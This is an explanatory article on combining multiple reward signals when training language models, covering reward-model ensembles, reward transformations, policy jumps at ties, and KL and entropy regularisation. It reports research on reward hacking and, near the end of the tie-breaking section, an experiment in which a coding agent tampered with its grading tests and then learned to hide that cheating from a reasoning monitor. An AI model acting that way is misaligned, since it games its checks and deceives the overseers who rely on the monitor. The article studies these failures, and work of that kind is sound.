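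Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three of these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Overoptimisation is when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall. To measure it, they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled the training data for smaller reward models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

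They first used the ensembles to choose the best of up to 12,500 sampled responses. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70 to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With noisy labels, disagreement between the models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy was exploiting errors that the models didn't share.

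Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

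On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the largest reward models tested were used to pick the best of several samples, and a still larger reward model compared that sample with the original policy's output. Samples picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons. Those picked by the mean of five models that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and those picked by the mean of five models from separate pretraining runs won 90%. The choice of rule mattered less than the variety of the models. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, though it slightly outperformed the mean at the smaller model sizes on this task.

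No combining rule can correct an error that all the reward models share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and lost their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The ensembles rewarded these changes as much as the individual reward models did.

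Coste and colleagues could easily have missed such errors because they used a reward model as their standard of truth. If that model also overrated lists, a policy that wrote more lists would appear to be improving. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a sign of this problem. They detected more reward hacking, meaning exploitation of errors in the reward, with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than with an evaluator trained on that data. Their results are therefore the better guide to what ensembles can do, although both studies used models that are small by current standards.

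Later work has tried to make ensembles use less compute or be more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several approaches, including ensembles that share most of their network, averages of the models' parameters instead of their scores, and mixtures of experts, in which a gate sets each specialist's weight. Xu's constant of 1 applies to such a mixture only if the weights depend on the prompt and not on the scores.

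### Limiting what a high score is worth

Another approach is to reduce the benefit of very high scores, which an ensemble can't do if its members share the same error. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the usual way of training reward models. People compare two responses to a prompt, and the model learns scores for which the probability of preferring the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Each score r then becomes

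$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where r_ref is the score of a reference response that is good enough. The transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Its slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is always below 1. Three points below the reference, the slope is 0.95, so an error passes through almost in full. It is 0.12 at two points above the reference and less than 0.01 at five points above.

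Wang and colleagues compare a response that people would prefer to the reference 99% of the time with one they would prefer 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by ten. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. The smaller change seems more sensible, since a reward model probably can't distinguish between two such good responses.

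For several goals, they add the transformed scores. If the judgements on each goal are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every goal. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed sum is higher for the balanced response, because its probability of being good on both goals is about 1.8 times as high (0.81 against about 0.45). The transformation also limits how far an error on one goal can offset a failure on another. A response three points below the reference on harmlessness can't score above −3.05 in total, however much the other reward model overrates its helpfulness.

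They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with two reward models of 220 million parameters. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. The transformed sum produced more responses that beat the original model's median on both goals, and the advantage was greatest when training had moved the policy far from the original model. In separate runs on single goals, the transformation also reduced two habits that earn undeserved reward: writing lists, which ensembles failed to remove, and telling users to consult a professional. The transformation reduces the reward a policy gains by exploiting such an error further, but it doesn't detect the error.

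The logistic transformation depends on the choice of reference, and fixing the reference at zero gave worse results than using raw scores. Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt without changing its predictions. A weighted sum passes the constant on to every response equally, so their ranking doesn't change. A nonlinear rule may treat the constant as a real difference in quality. The minimum of five reward models, for example, could return the score of whichever model has the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

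### Errors that cancel in the sum

Component rewards can also be badly wrong while their sum is exactly right. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study reward vectors learned from comparisons in which people may also call two options incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. They prove that, in their model, even unlimited comparisons determine only the sum of the objectives' scores, not the individual scores. With two objectives, the data can't show which score belongs to which objective or how far apart the scores are. If the developer overestimates people's sensitivity to conflicts between objectives, the learned scores move closer together, because the same answers then imply smaller conflicts.

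In the running example, suppose the learned differences are a tenth of the true ones:

| Action | True scores | Learned scores | Sum, true and learned | True minimum | Learned minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (5.5, 4.5) | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | (0, 10) | (4.5, 5.5) | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| C | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, the error has no effect. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the learned scores rank policies as the true scores would with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, which are much closer to the point where the best action switches. Taking the minimum of the learned scores ranks both extreme actions above C, the only balanced action, which is the wrong order if each response has to be balanced.

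With three or more objectives, infinitely many reward vectors fit the same comparisons. Equal weights still give the correct best policy, and weights close to equal still select Pareto optimal policies. For three objectives and very unequal weights, Drago and colleagues can guarantee only approximate Pareto optimality. A developer who checks only the total of a learned reward vector could therefore find no error, then get the wrong policy after changing the weights or switching to a nonlinear rule.

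## Why the optimal policy can jump when the combined reward barely changes

If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, a weighted sum never magnifies an error in the component rewards, but a tiny error can still completely change the policy that maximises the sum. The jump happens between the effective reward and the optimal policy, a link that Xu breaks into three steps: the reward determines the optimal action values Q\*, those values determine the set of best actions in each state, and the policy chooses from that set. The first step is always smooth, so any jump comes from the other two.

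### From rewards to action values

Suppose that two rewards never differ by more than ε, and let D be the largest difference between their Q\* values in any state and for any action. In the Bellman equation, the immediate rewards differ by at most ε. The best next values, which are multiplied by γ, differ by at most D, because the highest number in a list can't move further than the numbers in the list do. Therefore

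$$D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D, \quad\text{so}\quad D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9, shifting every reward by up to 0.01 changes the action values by at most 0.1. This bound covers the worst case, in which the reward shifts by the full 0.01 at every step.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the bound is infinite. Language model training often uses no discounting, but it commonly scores only the finished response. The optimal value of a token is then the highest score that any continuation can reach, so an error of ε in the scores changes that value by at most ε.

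### From action values to the best action

In the running example, essay A earns 10 for correctness and 0 for brevity, written (10, 0). The one-word guess B earns (0, 10), and the middling answer C earns (4, 4). With equal weights, A and B tie at 5 and C scores 4, so the set of best actions is {A, B}. If B's effective reward rises by 0.001, the set shrinks to {B}.

Xu shows that a small enough change in the reward can remove actions from this set but can't add actions that were clearly worse. For example, C can't become a best action unless some effective reward changes by at least 0.5. This one-sided guarantee, called upper hemicontinuity, limits which actions the new policy can choose, but the new policy can still be very different from the old one.

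Xu proves that the optimal policy is continuous in the reward if the best action is unique, both for the original reward and for all rewards close to it. A language model chooses between separate tokens, and such a choice can't change slightly. Its optimal policy therefore stays the same until the reward reaches a tie, and then it jumps.

Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. Xu measures its size by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. If the policy gives m tied actions equal probability and a tiny change makes one of them the only best action, the distance is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. Choosing with unequal probabilities doesn't remove the jump either. Suppose actions A and B are tied, and the optimal policy always picks A on one side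 of the tie and always picks B on the other. Whatever probabilities the policy gives A and B at the tie, it is at least 0.5 away from the optimal policy on one of the two sides.

### Solving backwards for the reward

It is harder to prove that a tie causes a jump when the problem has many steps, because changing one reward also alters the value of every earlier state that can lead to it. Xu avoids tracking these effects by choosing the new action values first and then finding the reward that produces them:

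1. Start with a reward for which actions a₁ and a₂ tie in state s₀, and suppose the policy chooses a₁.
2. Add ε to the value of a₂ in s₀. If states and actions are finite, leave every other value alone. In continuous spaces, Xu adds a smooth bump that fades to zero around that point.
3. Rearrange the Bellman equation to find the reward that goes with the new values:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

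4. Compare this reward with the original. The first term has moved by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so no reward has changed by more than (1 + γ)ε.

Action a₂ is now the only best action in s₀, because it leads the actions it used to tie with by ε and still leads all the others. This is true however small ε is, so the policy keeps choosing a₂ even as ε shrinks and the new reward approaches the original one.

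For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an earlier action with zero reward leads to the choice between A, B and C. With A and B tied at 5, the earlier action has a value of 4.5. We can make B the only best action by raising its value to 5.1 while keeping the earlier action's value at 4.5. The formula then gives B a reward of 5.1 and the earlier action a reward of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5.1 = −0.09. This negative reward cancels the effect that B's higher value would otherwise have on the earlier state.

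### Several component rewards

Xu extends each result to his effective reward with fixed, state-dependent weights. This reward has Lipschitz constant 1 in its components, so if no component changes by more than ε, the action values change by at most ε/(1 − γ). For a combining rule with Lipschitz constant L, the bound is Lε/(1 − γ). The optimal policy is continuous where the best action is unique nearby and discontinuous at ties.

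To show that changes in the components can cause a jump, Xu finds the required change in the effective reward as before, then adds it to every component. Because the weights add up to 1, the effective reward changes by exactly that amount. This construction requires every grader to make the same error at once, which seems unlikely if they measure different things. But one faulty grader is enough if its error is larger. For example, if brevity has a constant weight of 0.1, its score must change by 0.1 to change the effective reward by 0.01.

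Xu's bound for fixed weights doesn't depend on how much the rewards conflict, so it rules out his suggestion that strong conflict may make the effective reward highly sensitive to changes in any one of them. But when two rewards favour opposite actions, responses as different as an essay and a one-word guess can tie in the weighted sum. Tied actions are more likely to have similar scores on both rewards if the rewards mostly agree.

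### Kinks in the best weighted score

Changing the weights also changes the effective reward. Raising the weight on correctness from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the optimal policy from B to A, but it changes each action's effective reward by at most 0.2.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best weighted score is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, and the proof also shows where the optimal policy can change. It divides the possible weights into regions according to which action is best in each state. Within a region the policy is fixed, so its score is a weighted sum of fixed component values and is linear in the weights. With q actions and p states there are at most qᵖ regions, one for each deterministic policy. The graph of the best score can bend only where regions meet, and there the policies from both sides have the same score.

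With two objectives and weights w and 1 − w, the slope of the best score is V₁ − V₂, the difference between the optimal policy's two component values. In the example, the slope is −10 while B is optimal and +10 while A is, so it changes by 20 at the kink, even though the best score is 5.1 at both w = 0.49 and w = 0.51. The best score is convex in w, so its slope never decreases as w rises, and raising the weight on correctness never makes the optimal policy less correct. The developer can therefore predict the direction of a jump, but needs to know the other policies to predict its size or the weight at which it happens.

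An optimal policy can also change where there is no kink. If two wordings earn the same score on every component, they tie at all weights, so the policy may switch between them without changing any of its scores. The switch would matter only if users cared about something that none of the rewards measured.

Jumps on individual prompts can add up to a gradual change over a large set of prompts. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has its own essay and one-word guess, and the weights at which the best answer switches are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 then switches about 33 answers. Average correctness barely changes, but the people who sent those 33 prompts get completely different answers. If the best answer switched at the same weight for every prompt, all 1,000 answers would change together.

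### The action gap

The action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best in a given state, measures how close the policy is to a jump. Let the gap be Δ. A reward error of at most ε can lower the best action's value by ε/(1 − γ) and raise its rival's by the same amount. The best action therefore stays best as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}{2}$$

Xu's backward construction gives a limit from the other side. Lower the value of the best action by Δ/2, raise that of its rival by Δ/2, and solve for the reward. The two actions now tie, and no reward has changed by more than (1 + γ)Δ/2. The smallest change that produces a tie in that state therefore lies between these two limits. At γ = 0.9, they are 0.05Δ and 0.95Δ. In a single-step problem they coincide at Δ/2, which gives exact figures for the running example:

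| Weight on correctness | Best action | Next best | Gap | Error needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B (7) | C (4) | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | B (5.5) | A (4.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | B (5.1) | A (4.9) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.499 | B (5.01) | A (4.99) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A policy is safe in every state only if the error is small compared with its smallest gap. A long response contains thousands of choices between tokens, and some of the gaps are likely to be tiny. Many of those choices will be between synonyms, but a gap of 0.02 could equally separate answering a question from refusing it.

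The gap also helps to estimate how likely a jump is. Xu proves that some arbitrarily small change makes the policy jump at a tie, but many other changes don't. For example, raising A's and B's rewards by the same amount leaves them tied. Suppose that at a weight of 0.49 the errors in A's and B's rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A then has about a 0.2% chance of overtaking B. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is about 8%. Even with the smaller errors, a long response containing 1,000 independent choices with the same gap would have about a 90% chance of at least one switch.

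### How often ties occur

If states and actions are finite, a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution has an exact tie between action values with probability zero. This is because each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward, as the backward construction shows, and a tie requires two of those values to be equal. Similarly, a randomly chosen weight is almost certain not to be exactly 0.5.

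This is less reassuring for a developer who adjusts the weights. A continuous path between two settings of the weights with different optimal policies must cross a tie somewhere, even though any particular point on the path is unlikely to be a tie. People also often choose equal weights or round numbers instead of drawing weights at random, which makes ties more likely when the rewards are round numbers too.

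Binary rewards make ties common. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, all correct answers tie, whatever their length or style. Xu points out that the action values tie too. Without discounting, every token from which the model can still reach a correct answer has an optimal value of 1, including a token that begins a mistake the model could later correct. Discounting breaks some of these ties. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth about 0.90 if the reward comes 100 tokens later and 0.41 if it comes 900 tokens later. Xu's theorems assume γ below 1, so in his setting a long and a short correct answer tie only if something offsets the discount.

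Adding more binary rewards removes some ties but can create others. Three binary rewards have eight possible patterns of success and failure, but only four possible totals if they are weighted equally. For example, if the rewards are for correctness, brevity and format, a correct, long answer ties with a wrong, short one when both have the right format. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give each pattern a different total, but responses with the same pattern still tie.

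When actions are continuous, the best action can often change gradually with the weights. Suppose a robot chooses a steering angle a and its two rewards are −(a − 1)² and −(a + 1)². With weights w and 1 − w, the best angle is 2w − 1, which moves smoothly from −1 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1, even though the rewards conflict. If an obstacle blocks all angles between −0.5 and 0.5, however, the best angle jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 as w passes 0.5.

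Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) describe a similar pattern in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. They train a single policy for many related tasks by giving it a numerical description of the current reward or of the environment's dynamics. Their method benefits when similar tasks have similar optimal policies. They write that small changes can sometimes cause abrupt jumps, but that the optimal policy usually changes continuously, with only sparse discontinuities. They add that exceptions can be contrived, but that they observed none in practice. This is an informal observation from tasks such as a game of tag and a version of Ms. Pacman, and it doesn't show that jumps are equally sparse for language models trained on binary rewards, which are an obvious source of ties.

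### What a jump costs

Jumps in the policy don't imply large losses in effective reward. Let R be the correct effective reward and R̂ a faulty version that differs from it by at most ε everywhere. Let π\* be optimal for R and π̂ optimal for R̂. For any fixed policy, the two rewards give values that differ by at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

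Writing V for values under R and V̂ for values under R̂, the loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

The first and third parts each compare the two values of a single policy, so neither exceeds ε/(1 − γ). The second is zero or negative, because π̂ is optimal for the faulty reward. Therefore

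$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof makes no assumption about gaps or ties, so it holds even if π̂ and π\* never choose the same action. Returns span at most the reward range divided by 1 − γ, and the loss is at most 2ε divided by the reward range, as a share of that span. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 2% of the span.

Suppose the weight on correctness is 0.501, so that A scores 5.01 and B scores 4.99. If a fault lowers A's measured score by 0.011 and raises B's by the same amount, the measured scores become 4.999 and 5.001, and the best policy switches to B. The correct effective reward falls by 0.02, which is within the bound of 0.022, but correctness falls from 10 to 0 and brevity rises from 0 to 10. The bound allows this because it limits only the change in the total, where the loss on correctness and the gain on brevity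 almost cancel.

The bound is reassuring only to the extent that the weights were chosen carefully. If the developer carefully judged a point of brevity to be worth almost exactly as much as a point of correctness, they have little reason to mind the switch. But if they guessed the weights, a loss of 0.02 in the weighted sum is almost no guide to how much worse the new policy is. Developers can detect a switch by logging the value of each component separately.

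The proof also requires ε to bound the error everywhere. Fluri and colleagues showed that, for learned rewards, a low average error doesn't guarantee such a bound.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

These results describe optimal policies, but training rarely finds one. When actions are nearly tied, their advantages are close to zero, so ordinary policy updates are too. The policy may therefore still mix these actions when training ends.

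A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the agent can choose only A or B, starts with equal probabilities, and adjusts one parameter per action by following the exact gradient of the expected reward. The table gives the probability of A after 1,000 and 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Weight on correctness | Optimal policy | 1,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 3% | 0.3% |
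| 0.499 | 0% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.5 | Any | 50% | 50% |
| 0.501 | 100% | 72% | 97% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 97% | 99.7% |

The trained policy changes continuously with the weight, even though the optimal policy jumps at 0.5. Longer training makes the trained policy change more steeply, so two runs with slightly different weights can have similar policies at first and different ones later.

GRPO removes much of this smoothing because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If a group contains two copies of A and two of B, the advantages at a weight of 0.499 are −1 for A and +1 for B, the same as at 0.1. At 0.501 the signs reverse but the sizes stay the same. A reward gap of 0.02 therefore produces advantages as large as a gap of 8 does. If the responses also differ in other ways that affect their scores, that variation increases the standard deviation, and the size of the gap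 matters again.

Xu notes that training also adds noise, because random batches of data and approximate gradients continually disturb the policy. He argues that this noise can keep the policy from settling when many actions are tied, and that it helps explain why repeated runs with the same settings can differ. His theory doesn't model this process, so it can't predict how often training will cross a tie or how far the policy will then move. He ran perturbation experiments on a multimodal model, but says the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

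### Breaking ties on purpose

A developer can also use this sensitivity deliberately, by adding a small reward that breaks a tie among several policies in favor of the preferred one. Xu proves that for any two tied actions and any ε above zero, some reward change of at most ε makes the second action strictly better than the first. The proof uses the same backward construction, with the added value scaled down to ε/(1 + γ).

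Xu links these ties to goals missing from the training reward, such as a required format when only correctness is scored. If the policy reaches a point where it can answer correctly with or without the format, and following the format would improve on its usual behaviour, then the policy is suboptimal under the complete reward. A small format bonus breaks the tie, and the optimal policy then always uses the format.

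A tie-breaker has to be large enough to outweigh errors in the rewards but too small to override the main objective. Take a single score per response, with an error of at most ε. Let b be the difference that the tie-breaker makes between two tied responses, and Δ the gap in the main reward between a good response and a bad one. The right choice is certain if

$$2\varepsilon < b < \Delta - 2\varepsilon$$

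The first inequality ensures that the errors can't reverse the tie-breaker, and the second that a bad response can't win by earning the extra reward. With a gap of 1 and errors of up to 0.05, b can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If the errors reach a quarter of the gap, no value of b satisfies both inequalities.

Xu's main practical example is Length-Controlled Policy Optimization, a 2025 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck. The prompt tells the model how many tokens to use, and the reward is

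$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n\rvert$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens used, and α is 0.0003. By Xu's account, the trained models learned to match the requested length. They were also more accurate at every length budget than a baseline with a hard token limit.

The penalty can do more than break ties, even with a small coefficient. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by more than 3,333 tokens subtracts more than a correct answer earns. Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens, and the model solves a hard problem 60% of the time at that length and 80% of the time with 2,000 tokens. The average rewards are 0.6 for the shorter answer and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the longer one, so training favors the shorter answer even though it is 20 percentage points less accurate.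 If α were 0.0001, the longer answer would have the higher average reward, 0.7 to 0.6. The penalty acts only as a tie-breaker when both lengths give the same chance of success. The reported results are therefore good evidence that a small coefficient can control length, but they don't show that it does so by breaking ties.

A tie-breaker can also select the wrong policy if the extra reward measures the wrong thing. Xu discusses an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a coding agent had learned to cheat by tampering with the tests that graded its programs. The researchers added a penalty whenever a monitor detected signs of cheating in the agent's written reasoning. The agent then solved more problems honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. The penalty discouraged visible cheating but didn't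 distinguish honest work from hidden cheating. Xu interprets the result as a policy jump, but he acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown and may not have been small.

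## What entropy and KL penalties do to this sensitivity

An optimal policy can change abruptly when two actions are nearly tied, because it gives all the probability to the action with the higher value, however small the difference. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty makes each action's probability depend on the size of that difference, so the optimal policy changes gradually as the rewards change.

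### The softmax policy

Take a single choice with effective rewards r(a), and add an entropy bonus of strength α. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Now define the softmax policy

$$\pi_\alpha(a) = \frac{\exp(r(a)/\alpha)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \exp(r(b)/\alpha)$$

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = α log π_α(a) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

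$$J(\pi) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so only the softmax policy maximises the objective. It gives tied actions equal probabilities, and an action that leads another by α is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

In the running example, the essay A earns (10, 0) for correctness and brevity, the one-word guess B earns (0, 10), and the middling answer C earns (4, 4). The probability of A is then:

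| Weight on correctness | No bonus | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 38% |
| 0.499 | 0% | 12% | 45% | 42% |
| 0.5 | Any | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.501 | 100% | 88% | 55% | 43% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 46% |

All three bonuses make the policy continuous in the weight, but this doesn't help much. At α = 0.01, a developer who changes the weight in steps of 0.02 would see the policy appear to jump. Even at α = 1, only the probabilities change smoothly, and each user still gets an essay, a guess or a middling answer.

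The strength of the entropy bonus, α, also has to suit the scale of the rewards, because with the bonus in place, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α.

### How far the policy can move

When a task has several steps, the best policy is a softmax of action values instead of immediate rewards. Those values follow a softened Bellman equation, in which α log Σ exp(Q/α) replaces the maximum over actions. The smooth Tchebycheff rule uses a similar function to smooth the combining rule rather than the policy.

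Xu uses this to limit how far the policy can move. With weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, changing the component rewards by at most ε still changes the action values by at most ε/(1 − γ), because the softened maximum can't move further than its inputs do. If no action value changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in the softmax probabilities add up to at most δ/α. The total variation distance is half that sum, so in every state

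$$d_{TV} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The same bound applies to a change in the weights if ε is the resulting change in the effective reward. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes that reward by at most 0.2. In this single-step problem, with γ = 0, the bound is 0.1 at α = 1, close to the true distance of 0.084. At α = 0.1 the true distance is 0.76, but the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

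The bound is very weak for long sequences. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, it multiplies ε by 50,000, so it provides no guarantee for reward changes above 0.00002. It also covers only the next token. Changes can accumulate over a response of 1,000 tokens, and guaranteeing that the distribution of whole responses moves by at most 0.1 would require a reward change below 0.000000002.

If a whole response counts as one action, the factor is only 1/(2α), or 50. Changing every score by up to 0.001 then moves the distribution of responses by at most 0.05. Treating the response as one action better describes undiscounted training in which only the finished response is scored. The entropy of the whole response equals the expected sum of the entropies of its token choices, so treating each token as an action gives the same solution. The factor of 50,000 comes from allowing an error at every token.

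A plain entropy bonus is a poor choice for whole responses because there are so many ways to write nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 100 random tokens have an entropy of about 1,150 nats. With an entropy coefficient of α = 0.01, the bonus adds 11.5 points, compared with 1 point for a correct answer, so the best policy would write almost nothing but random tokens. A KL penalty avoids this problem because a reasonable reference model assigns nonsense very little probability.

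### Reweighting a reference model

A KL penalty of strength β subtracts β KL(π‖π_ref) from the average reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative divergence into two parts, the policy's entropy and the average of log π_ref. The penalty is therefore an entropy bonus combined with an extra reward of β log π_ref(a), and the softmax formula gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

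The reference model stays fixed when the reward changes, so Xu's argument gives the same bound with β in place of α.

With a KL penalty, the reference model affects the compromise as if it were another component reward. Suppose it chooses A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. At β = 1, A and B become equally likely when the weight on correctness is 0.36, instead of 0.5. At β = 0.1, that weight is 0.486. Two developers who use the same rewards and weights but start from different models can therefore get different policies.

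Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, treat closeness to an earlier policy as an explicit objective. They show that several existing methods for learning from stored data or from a teacher amount to optimizing a weighted sum of task reward and closeness. The penalty's strength is then another weight the developer has to choose, and usually no single value works best for all tasks.

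### Weighted sums as geometric means

Suppose a developer trains one specialist per reward, each with the same reference model and the same β. Specialist i is proportional to π_ref exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each specialist to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(a)^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

provided that the weights add up to 1. The right-hand side is the policy that training on the weighted sum would produce. That policy is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

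With a uniform reference model and β = 5, the running example gives:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness | 69.6% | 9.4% | 21.0% |
| Trained on brevity | 9.4% | 69.6% | 21.0% |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 39.5% | 39.5% | 21.0% |

The geometric mean gives C more probability than either specialist does, because multiplying their probabilities favours responses that neither specialist makes very unlikely. Choosing a specialist at random for each response gives the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is also the best fit under Distillation of a Mixture of Experts, a method proposed by Abdolmaleki and colleagues that trains one policy to match the specialists in proportion to their weights. Like Abdolmaleki's earlier method, this method can make the result independent of each reward's units by limiting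 how far each specialist moves from the current policy.

If the specialists have different penalty strengths, the geometric mean gives reward i a weight proportional to wᵢ/βᵢ. Halving one specialist's β thus doubles the relative weight on its reward.

### Changing the weights without retraining

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity to combine language models as they generate text. At each step, the method raises each specialist model's probability for a token to that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Changing the weights requires no retraining, but several models must be in memory at once, and they must share a tokenizer.

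They tested the method on three Llama-2-7B models trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, it achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. It did less well than retraining on the weighted reward when the goals were harmlessness and humour. They also combined three models trained for coding, safety and general response quality:

| Model or weights (coding, safety, general) | Coding score | Maths score | Toxic output |
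|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33 | 5 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44 | 0.58 |

The last mixture was better at coding than the coding model, but the equal mixture was worse than all three models. These results suggest that developers should test a mixture before relying on it. They aren't a clean test of the identity, because the models differ in size and the coding model learned from examples without a reward.

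Weights can also be negative, as long as they add up to 1. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave enthusiastic advice about burning down a house. Anyone with access to both specialists' output probabilities could do this without training a harmful model.

The identity applies to whole responses. Multiplying probabilities one token at a time only approximates it, because this ignores how strongly the specialists will disagree later in the text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can reduce quality. They also prove that the loss from imperfect specialists is at most proportional to the largest error in their log-probabilities, by a factor that grows exponentially with the limit on how far the specialists are from the reference model.

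The jump also returns in any regularised policy when users turn off random sampling and always pick the most probable token. In the example with β = 5, A and B are almost equally probable at weights of 0.49 and 0.51. The choice between these weights barely affects sampled responses, but it switches the most probable response from B to A.

*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) applies a similar identity at each step of a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. Each specialist's step follows a normal distribution, and a weighted product of normal distributions is also normal. If two specialists have equal variances and means of 0 and 10, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a combined mean of 3. The paper derives exact formulas for the mean and variance under its step-by-step training objective.

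### Other measures of distance

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, often called reverse KL, is KL(π‖π_ref), and forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two responses, one scores 1 point more, and β is 0.1. The worse response keeps a probability of 0.005% under reverse KL and 4.8% under forward KL, because forward KL heavily penalises a policy for almost never giving a response that the reference model gives often.

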